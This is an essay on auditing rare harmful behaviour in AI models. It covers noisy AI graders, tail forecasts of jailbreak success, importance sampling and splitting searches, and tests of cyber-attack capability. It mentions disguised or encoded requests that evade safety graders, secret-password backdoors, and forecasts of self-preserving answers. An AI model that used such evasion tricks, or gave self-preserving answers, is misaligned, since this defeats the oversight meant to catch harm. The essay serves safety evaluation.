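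Even a perfect sample would miss very rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to red-teaming.

Agents are also harder to test because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI instead had another AI model imitate the tools, and tested this approach on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. The imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only network services. A model asked to pick out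 the real session then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked that access, the figure was 11.6%.

### When most of the flags are false

All the rates from the simulation are rates of flagged replies. Because OpenAI used the same graders for the forecasts and the outcomes, a close match shows that it can predict what its graders will flag, though those flags could be wrong.

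A grader makes two kinds of error. Its true-positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Suppose a model produces harm once in 10,000 outputs, and the grader has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.5%. One million outputs then give these results:

| | Outputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
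|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 5,095 | about 994,905 |

Fewer than 2% of the flags are real, and an auditor who reported the flag rate as the harm rate would overstate it 51-fold.

Changes in the harm rate are also hard to see in the flag rate. If the harm rate rose tenfold, to one in 1,000, the flag rate would rise only from 0.51% to 0.59%. Someone comparing flag rates before and after release might well dismiss that increase of about 17%.

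If the auditor knows both error rates, the correction is simple. With a true harm rate of h,

flag rate = TPR × h + FPR × (1 − h),

and solving for h gives

h = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Here the formula gives (0.0050945 − 0.005) / (0.95 − 0.005) = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

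Small errors in the FPR cause large relative errors in the estimated harm rate, because the calculation subtracts the FPR from a flag rate that is almost equal to it. Changing the assumed FPR from 0.50% to 0.49% doubles the estimate, and changing it to 0.51% makes the estimate negative.

No affordable amount of hand-labelling can pin down the FPR that precisely. Suppose people label 2,000 harmless outputs and compare their labels with the grader's. The standard error of the estimated FPR is

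√(0.005 × 0.995 / 2,000) = 0.00158,

so the 95% margin is about 0.31 percentage points either way. That is 31 times the harm rate the auditor is looking for. The corrected estimate could be anywhere from zero to about 3,400 harmful outputs per million, when the true number is 100. To reduce the margin to the size of the harm rate itself, people would have to label about 1.9 million outputs, which is more than the grader was supposed to save them from reading.

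The FPR of 0.5% is an assumption, and good graders can have a much lower one on some harms. OpenAI's grader for extremism flagged fewer than one in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2, so its FPR on those replies can't have been much higher than that. But we can't tell from the flag rate alone whether most of the flags were correct. That depends on how the FPR compares with the harm rate, which may be far below one in 100,000 for catastrophic harms.

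### Error rates that change with the model

Estimating the TPR is harder because it requires harmful outputs, and 2,000 random outputs from this model would contain 0.2 of them on average. The auditor has to get them from another source, such as red-team campaigns. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction still works when the share of harmful outputs differs between the labelled set and the test set, provided that the grader's error rates on harmful and on harmless outputs are each the same in both sets.

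That condition often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI graders mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, TPR − FPR was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, barely better than guessing. Estimating the error rates on one model and reusing them for the other can lead an auditor to conclude with high confidence that the better model is worse, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. A grader's error rates can change from one model to another even if its prompt stays the same, so the auditor needs new labels for outputs from the candidate model.

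Attacks make the problem worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety graders sometimes performed close to chance on outputs from unfamiliar attacks and models. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), acrostics were one of the two most effective ways to disguise requests to the tested models, yet seven graders each caught fewer than one in seven of the resulting unsafe responses. If the auditor assumes a TPR of 95% and it is actually 10%, the corrected harm rate will be about a tenth of the true one.

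### Testing a limit with a noisy grader

An auditor may only need to show that the harm rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a version of the reversed test that allows for the grader's errors. People label a small set of outputs to estimate the TPR and FPR, and the grader then labels a much larger set. The auditor converts the limit on the harm rate, a, into a limit on the flag rate:

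a′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a.

The model passes only if its flag rate is below a′ by a safety margin. For a 5% chance of false certification, the margin is

1.645 × √[a′(1 − a′)/N + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀],

where N is the number of outputs that the grader labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs that people label. The three terms allow for chance in the flag rate, the TPR and the FPR.

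This example uses the same grader and model, with a million graded outputs and hand labels for 100 harmful and 2,000 harmless ones. For a limit of 1%, a′ is 1.45% and the margin is 0.26 percentage points, so the flag rate has to be below about 1.18%. The model's flag rate is 0.51%, so it passes easily. For a limit of 0.1%, the flag rate would have to be below 0.34%. Even a model that never produced harmful outputs would normally fail, because the grader would wrongly flag 0.5% of its outputs.

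The lowest limit this model could typically pass is about 0.28%. It would be 0.023% if the auditor knew the grader's error rates exactly. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap", and here it is about twelvefold.

People could get a tighter upper bound on the harm rate by reading 2,000 random outputs from the model than by using the million machine-graded outputs. If they found nothing harmful, which would happen 82% of the time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.15%.

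Feng and colleagues derive the general condition. When the labelled sets are large, the grader improves on human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)],

where R is the true harm rate. If R is one in 10,000, the limit is close to it and the TPR is 95%, the FPR has to be below about one in 12,000. An FPR of 0.5% is nearly 60 times too high. The rough reason is that harmful outputs are the main source of chance variation in a purely human count, while in the corrected count it is the grader's false flags. A grader that raises more false flags than there are harmful outputs therefore adds more noise than it removes.

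Graders can be too inaccurate to help even when the outcome is common. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although a grader did meet that standard on an easier benchmark. Feng and colleagues found that their test could considerably outperform human labels when the grader was accurate, but their main illustration uses a limit of 25%. They also warn that the test's normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures, the case for which an auditor of catastrophic risks would want to use it.

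### Having people review the flags

The grader is better used to decide which outputs people should read. In the example, reviewers would read about 5,095 flagged outputs and confirm 95 of them. At five minutes each, that takes about 425 hours, compared with more than 83,000 hours to read all one million outputs. The auditor no longer has to subtract an uncertain FPR. Dividing the 95 confirmed cases by the TPR gives an estimate of 100 per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 80 to 120 if the TPR is correct.

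The reviewers have to be very accurate because nearly everything they read is harmless. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless outputs, they add 50 false cases to the 95 real ones. A second reviewer should check every confirmed case, which is practical because there are so few.

Reviewing flagged outputs can't recover the harmful ones that the grader missed. If the grader catches only 10% of harmful outputs, reviewers will confirm about ten per million instead of 95, so a worse grader makes the model look safer. Reading a random sample of unflagged outputs is a weak check for these misses. In the example, the grader misses five harmful outputs per million, so reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged outputs would have only a 5% chance of finding one. If they found none, there could still be almost 300 missed cases per million, about three times as many as they had confirmed.

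The auditor can measure how often the grader misses harmful outputs more efficiently by planting known harmful outputs among the real ones before grading. If the grader flags all of 300 independent planted outputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true positive rate on outputs of that kind is at least 99%. The planted set should include disguised, encoded and foreign-language answers, with a separate count for each, since a grader can catch almost every plain answer and still miss most of the disguised ones.

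## Estimating events too rare to appear in a sample

Even with a perfect grader, direct sampling needs millions of trials to measure a harm rate near one in a million. Two families of methods are meant to estimate such rates with fewer trials.

Extrapolation measures how close the test prompts came to producing harm, then extends the trend to larger numbers of prompts. It assumes that the trend continues beyond the data. Simulation steers the test towards harm, then corrects the count for the steering. It assumes that the steered test reaches all the main ways the harm can occur.

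### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal 99 times and a harmful answer the hundredth time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a prompt gets the harmful answer its elicitation probability. This probability is more informative than a single answer. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and one that gets it once in a billion will usually both be refused on a single try, but the first is much more likely to produce a harmful answer if the prompts are used repeatedly.

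The forecast takes four steps:

1. The tester estimates the elicitation probability, p, of every prompt in the test.
2. The tester converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, the tester works out what share of the test prompts scored at least that high, and fits a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of the shares.
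4. The tester extends the line to smaller shares. The score that a share of 1/n of prompts would reach is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

If ψ is the score, the line is

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Solving for the score gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, so the score rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold. This means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time.

Suppose the tester runs 1,000 prompts. The highest score stands for the worst of 1,000 prompts, and the tenth highest for the worst of 100. If −ln p is 10 for the tenth highest and 5 for the highest, it halves with each tenfold increase:

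| Prompts | −ln p of the worst prompt | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 10 | −2.30 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 (observed) | 5 | −1.61 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | −0.92 | 8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | −0.22 | 29% |

No prompt in the test worked even 1% of the time, but the tester should expect one of the first 100,000 prompts after release to work more than 25% of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share above a given level falls in a straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues assume their scores follow this pattern, partly by analogy with the regular improvement of language models with longer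 training. The theory also allows the other two patterns, in which the line bends.

The same fit can forecast the total risk from many weak prompts. If each prompt gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all prompts, where p is a prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer. With 100,000 prompts that each work once in 50,000 attempts on average, that chance is 86%, even though none of the prompts works reliably.

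### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make or handle each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, the harmful answer was one specific sentence containing a key fact. The team could calculate its probability from the tested model's word probabilities, without generating any answers.

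The team used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When forecasting the worst score among 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, the team was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

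The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or about 50-fold. Since 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or about 3,000-fold. An auditor can't correct for errors this large by multiplying every forecast by ten.

In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. An auditor who can't see the model's word probabilities has to rely on repeated sampling, which is expensive. The tenth-highest prompt in the worked example succeeds about once in 22,000 answers, so in a sample of 100 it would almost certainly look like a prompt that never works.

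The team also forecast how often different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was five percentage points, but it was 14 points when no system prompt in the test had led the model to choose such an answer, which is when a forecast is most needed.

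All these forecasts assume that prompts after release come from the same population as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues say they did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Even with a fixed population, a rare trick can make the forecast too low. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a disguise that always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing it, and the scores of the other prompts would not reveal it. The table's forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be 29%, although the true figure would be close to 100%.

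### Why tail fits are fragile

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily a small sample of extreme values can mislead. It studies the tail index, which describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. The index is zero for the straight-line Gumbel pattern, positive if extreme values are more common than that, and negative if there is a hard upper limit.

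In a pilot, Zhou ran 2,000 prompts through a small Qwen model, with and without random noise added to its inputs, and used an automatic classifier to score how toxic the answers were. The tail was the top 5% of scores, or 100 observations in each condition. The noise seemed to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. But with 30,000 prompts, the difference in tail index between the two conditions was only 0.009.

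A power calculation would have warned against the pilot. To detect a difference of Δ between two tail indexes near ξ with 80% power, each condition needs about

2 × 7.85 × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

tail observations. For a difference of 0.1 and an index near zero, that is 1,570, or about 31,400 prompts. With 100 observations and an index of about 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.26, so the apparent effect of 0.28 was barely larger than one standard error.

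Zhou found two other ways to get a false result. The classifier's scores can't go above 1, and the most toxic answers clustered just below that limit, which distorted the estimated shape. On a scale without a limit, the index was close to zero for all four models in the study. Zhou also compared the models using five definitions of the tail. One showed a clear difference between two models, but that difference disappeared when Zhou required the estimates to stay stable under neighbouring definitions.

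Zhou did not test Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which avoid some of these problems because their score has no upper limit and they assume a tail index of zero instead of estimating it. But the forecasts depend heavily on that assumption. In the worked example, the straight line, which assumes an index of zero, gives 29% for the worst of 100,000 prompts. Curves through the same two observed points give 9% with an index of −0.2 and 75% with an index of 0.2. By Zhou's formula, adapted to a single sample, telling an index of 0.2 from zero takes about 200 tail observations, and the forecast uses ten.

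Even if the line is straight, a slope estimated from ten points has a standard error of about a third of its value. That uncertainty alone gives the forecast for 100,000 prompts a range of 14% to 45%, counting only one standard error in each direction.

An auditor who uses the method should therefore refit the line with the top five, 20 and 50 scores, repeat the fits on random halves of the prompts, and publish the full range of forecasts. The auditor should also use 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000, then run all 10,000 to check the forecast. If the developer would delay release over a 29% forecast, these checks are a small burden compared with the delay. A low forecast is weaker grounds for release, since about a third of the published forecasts were too low.

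### Sampling where the harm is

Importance sampling replaces the ordinary prompt distribution with one in which the harm is more common. To correct for this, the auditor weights each harmful result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the ordinary probability of the prompt x that produced it and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help in the form of a play script, and a model answers 20% of those harmfully. The overall rate of harmful answers is then two in 100,000, so an auditor sampling directly would need 50,000 prompts to expect one. An auditor who suspects play scripts can instead run 500 of them alongside 500 ordinary prompts. About 100 of the scripts will get harmful answers. Because the auditor drew scripts about 5,000 times as often as users write them, each of those answers counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. The estimate is 100/5,000 divided by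 1,000 prompts, or two in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

Now suppose that one prompt in 5,000 is in a rare dialect, and the model also answers 20% of those harmfully. The true harm rate is now six in 100,000. The auditor doesn't know about the dialect, and there is a 2% chance that the 500 ordinary prompts will produce a harmful answer in it. In about 98% of audits, the estimate will still be two in 100,000, a third of the true rate. In the other 2%, a single harmful answer in the dialect will make the estimate more than 30 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many audits equals the true rate, but an auditor runs only one audit and will probably get a figure that is too low.

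Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced this form of the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a random prompt would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They measured the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion random prompts for each combination of model and prompt type. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model calls, so direct sampling would usually have produced no events.

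In tests, two kinds of importance sampling were more accurate than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The first kind changed the probability of each word in the prompt separately, favouring words that made the target more likely. The second changed one word at a time in a random walk through possible prompts, and it worked better on the larger models, where combinations of words mattered more.

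These rates are much lower than any practical direct test could measure, but the setting was artificial. The prompts were random strings, such as unrelated English words in a row, and a developer worried about a single token could block it. Importance sampling also fails if the search never finds a prompt that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a given code, even though it is possible to estimate the code's probability by treating the codes as random. The search would fail in the same way on a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password.

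Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the tester can calculate the ratio p(x)/q(x). This is usually impossible for handwritten attacks because nobody knows how likely a real user is to write the same prompt. Such attacks can therefore show that the harm is possible, but not how often it will happen.

### Splitting one rare event into likelier steps

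Multilevel splitting finds its way towards the harm gradually, so the auditor doesn't need to guess where it is. It needs a severity score that shows how close each response came to the harmful event. The probability of the event is then a product of larger probabilities:

P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(harm, given the last step).

The auditor might start with 100 random prompts and keep the ten whose responses score highest. Small random changes to those ten produce new prompts, and the auditor keeps a change only if the response still scores at least as high as the tenth-best response in the first round. Once there are 100 prompts again, the auditor keeps the best ten and repeats the process. Each round reaches a level that only one in ten prompts from the previous level would reach. Suppose that after three rounds, 20 of the 100 prompts produce the harmful event.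 The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002,

or two in 10,000, from about 400 evaluations. Direct sampling would expect one event in 5,000.

The estimate is still rough. If all the prompts within a round were independent, its standard error would be about 56% of its value, and direct sampling would need about 16,000 prompts to be as precise. The method therefore reduces the number of prompts by a factor of about 40 at best, and by less in practice because altered copies of the same prompt tend to get similar responses. The reduction grows quickly as the event gets rarer. An event with a probability of one in a million would take six steps of 0.1 and about 600 evaluations.

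*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to commercial models with a method called RARETRAP, which needs only the model's responses. A fixed formula turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, based on the vocabulary of a small open model called the surrogate. Slightly changing the random numbers changes the prompt, which makes the splitting possible. The harms studied are responses that run too long or repeat themselves, which are wasteful rather than dangerous.

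One run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 closely resembles the worked example. The event was a response of at least 6,000 tokens:

| Step | Response length reached | Share of the previous level | Running probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 tokens | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1,022 tokens | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2,243 tokens | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 tokens | 23.3% | 2.3 in 10,000 |

This took 3,700 evaluations because Eshra and colleagues use 1,000 prompts per level and carry 100 over to the next. They also advertise results from "as few as 200 evaluations", but in those cases at least a tenth of the random prompts caused the problem, so no splitting was necessary. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 of its first prompts.

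Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four test cases. In each case, the average of five RARETRAP runs was within the direct estimate's 95% confidence interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons and say that much lower estimates are unvalidated.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to Wu and Hilton's small models and rare tokens. The method alters the model's internal activations instead of its prompts because activations, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. The severity score is the gap between the target token and the model's preferred one. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering prompt and so estimated zero. Splitting mostly avoided this, but it draws activations from a fitted distribution that may not match those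 produced by real text. Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to this mismatch.

The best method also depended on which errors mattered more. Splitting did best overall when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, one of Wu and Hilton's activation methods did better because it tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule also penalizes underestimates more, with a tenfold underestimate penalized nearly five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. For a catastrophic harm, an auditor has good reason to prefer a method that errs on the high side, and should choose it before seeing the estimates.

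### Splitting a response as the model writes it

The same idea can work within a single response. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model's random choices lead to a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The method, which comes from simulations of molecules, starts many responses at once and pauses them every few words. At each pause, it copies partial responses from groups that seem more likely to lead to a harmful answer, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps the same total probability.

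Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and one has started to turn violent. The method makes 50 copies of it, each with a weight of 0.0002, and cuts the other 99 to 50. If ten of the violent copies end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated probability of harm is 10 × 0.0002 = 0.002. The estimate is unbiased however the method groups partial responses, but poor grouping makes it much less precise.

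The main test used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and the rare event was a highly toxic story. From about a million direct samples, Liu and colleagues estimated the true rate at 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of their method gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs of about 14,000 samples each. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself, so the estimate from a single run was unreliable. Reducing the standard error to 30% of the rate would take about 415,000 samples with this method, compared with about 900,000 for direct sampling.

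This twofold reduction in samples also required access to the model's internal activations, which helped sort the early fragments. A version that used only the toxicity score needed more than twice as many samples as direct sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show how it will end.

Liu and colleagues also tested larger open models with harmful requests, but the harmful answers were not very rare. Llama-3.1-8B produced them between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time in the three categories they highlight. For the two most common categories, disinformation and harassment, ordinary sampling with the same 1,024 responses would have been at least as precise as their method.

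Auditors may have to revise their definition of harm after a dispute, and the method's samples remain usable if the new definition is broader. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cut-off after sampling, the versions that used internal activations gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate at the lowest cut-off. Two other methods, which learn to generate the original event more often, gave estimates about 60% too low because they had rarely sampled the newly included stories.

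### Whether these methods get past the limit on direct testing

Kaur's limit of about one in 72,000 applies to direct sampling with yes-or-no results and assumes at most 100,000 prompts per harm. Wu and Hilton estimated rates as low as one in a billion from about 65,000 model calls, so the limit doesn't hold for every method.

The results on larger models are much less impressive. The RARETRAP estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 2.3 in 10,000, so 100,000 direct prompts, which Kaur's limit allows, would have produced about 23 such responses and measured the rate to within about 20%. RARETRAP saved a great deal of money, but it didn't measure a rate too low for direct testing. The weighted-ensemble test went slightly below one in 72,000, but on a tiny model and with only a twofold saving. For catastrophic harms in frontier models, Kaur's limit therefore still describes what auditors can do in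 practice.

The main obstacle to doing better is finding a useful severity score. A response of 2,243 tokens is clearly partway to 6,000, but a refusal to help with a pathogen may contain no sign of how close the model came to answering. If all refusals get the same score, the auditor has no basis for choosing which prompts to keep in each round of splitting. The auditor could use an AI grader to rate how much useful detail each response contains, but each round would then select the responses the grader rates highest, including harmless ones it overrates. People should therefore read the responses in the final round, which number only 100 in the worked example.

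A severity score can also steer the search away from the prompts that produce the harm. For example, prompts that draw out increasingly detailed textbook biology may score higher each round, while the model gives a working protocol only in response to a disguised request that scores zero until it succeeds. Splitting will then underestimate the rate, and several runs may agree because they all follow the same path.

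Access to the model is another obstacle for outside auditors. RARETRAP works through an ordinary commercial interface, but Wu and Hilton's searches, Parulekar and Liu's splitting and the best weighted-ensemble version all need the model's internals. Of Jones and colleagues' methods, the one that takes the least computation needs the model's word probabilities. A developer can run all of these on its own model, so an auditor who wants to use them should negotiate access in advance or have the developer run the auditor's code.

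Even an accurate estimate applies only to the kind of prompts used to produce it. When Eshra and colleagues changed the surrogate, which changes the random prompts, the estimated probability for the same model changed by up to a factor of 100. They describe their figures as controlled comparisons, not estimates of what will happen in use. Claude's safety filter also blocked 73% of the random prompts in the first round, which suggests they were unlike ordinary requests.

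A developer could make the test prompts more realistic by sampling them from a separate model trained to imitate real requests, much as Wu and Hilton suggest for future work. Splitting or importance sampling would then estimate a rate for something close to real traffic. Like OpenAI's replayed conversations, these prompts would still leave out attackers who adapt to the new model.

When a simulation produces the harm, the auditor has prompts and responses that others can check, so the result is useful even if the estimated rate is wrong. If the simulation finds nothing, the model may be unable to produce the harm, or the search may have missed the prompts that would elicit it. More simulated prompts of the same kind won't show which is true, so the auditor has to test directly whether the model has the ability.

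## Testing whether a capability exists at all

One verified success shows that a model has a capability, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure shows much less, because the testers may have given the model too little time, poor tools or a bad prompt. Failures are evidence against a capability only if a model that had it would probably have succeeded on the same test.

To take over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, a model must complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first model to do so. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected testers in April 2026, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. One success would have been enough to show that it could. AISI concluded that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself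 once someone has given it access. AISI drew no conclusion about well-defended targets, because the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI warned against concluding much from this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

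The auditor should also check any success by repeating the run and reading its record, because a model that finds the answer in the testing software hasn't shown that it can do the task.

### Effort and budget

Elicitation takes computing time as well as skill. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from larger token budgets, which cover everything a model reads and writes during a task. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly, and replaced old parts of long runs with summaries so the models could keep working. The table gives the average gain on five benchmarks from raising the usual token limit.

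| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

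Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. Testing at a fixed low budget may therefore underestimate the capabilities of each new generation by more than those of the last.

To check whether a budget was large enough, McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the score is still rising at the limit:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

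Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, its growth is 3/log₁₀(2), or about ten points. Growth below one point counts as flat. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Failure on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the capability.

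Even a flat curve doesn't prove the model has reached its limit, since better tools or a different way of using the tokens might raise the score. The team chose simple methods that work on any benchmark, so its results are a lower bound on what skilled testers could elicit.

Skilled elicitation also takes days of work. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first tries out tools and settings on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. This takes at least one to two weeks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, which tests models' biology capabilities, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its assessment. If a test this short finds no dangerous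 capability, the conclusion should be correspondingly cautious.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model succeeds at a task on 1% of independent attempts, an auditor who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An auditor who tries only once will see a failure 99% of the time and might conclude that the model lacks the ability.

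The formula fails if the attempts aren't independent. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeds about 50% of the time on tasks that take a human expert roughly two hours, but it always solved about a third of the tasks around that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 1% average success rate could likewise mean a 1% chance against every target, or certain success against one target in 100 and certain failure against the others. In the second case, 300 attempts on the same target are no better than one, and the attacker has to try different targets. The auditor should therefore run each task several times and report results for each task.

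Repeated attempts are also more useful when someone can recognise a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that further submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it didn't. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, so an auditor of cyber capabilities should count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A novice with ten versions of a laboratory protocol may not know which one is right, so counting any correct version gives an upper limit on the help the novice would get.

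### What ten attempts can show

Few auditors can afford hundreds of runs of a long attack. AISI ran most of the recent models ten times on The Last Ones, which leaves wide intervals for their success rates:

| Model | Completed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
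| GPT-5.5, as reported in May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The first GPT-5.5 figure comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and the others from AISI. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack twice as often as the earlier one, but the difference isn't statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to detect the difference with 80% power. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that it is more capable.

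A model that failed all ten runs could still have a success rate as high as 26%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. AISI gave some older models only five runs at the full budget, and a model that failed all five could have a success rate of up to 45% by the same bound.

Partial progress gives the auditor more information from each run. AISI reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. If a model fails every run but often reaches step 28, the auditor should expect a slightly better model, or the same model with a larger budget, to finish. If the model always stops at step three despite good tools and a flat growth curve, the case for inability is much stronger. A single hard step can still mislead the auditor, as the office-computing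 part of Cooling Tower did.

### Positive controls

The auditor measures a test's sensitivity by running it on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. The testers, time, tools, budget and scoring should match those used for the audited model. If the control often fails, the audited model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

A red-team campaign might succeed against 90% of capable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the model being audited, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, which cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. However, the auditor has to estimate both rates. If the 90% comes from 9 successes in 10 control runs, its 95% interval starts at 55.5%. At that rate, the campaign would miss a capable model 44.5% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would be 0.445/0.90, or about 0.5, which only halves the odds.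 With 90 successes in 100 control runs, the interval would start at 82%, and the likelihood ratio at that limit would be about 0.2.

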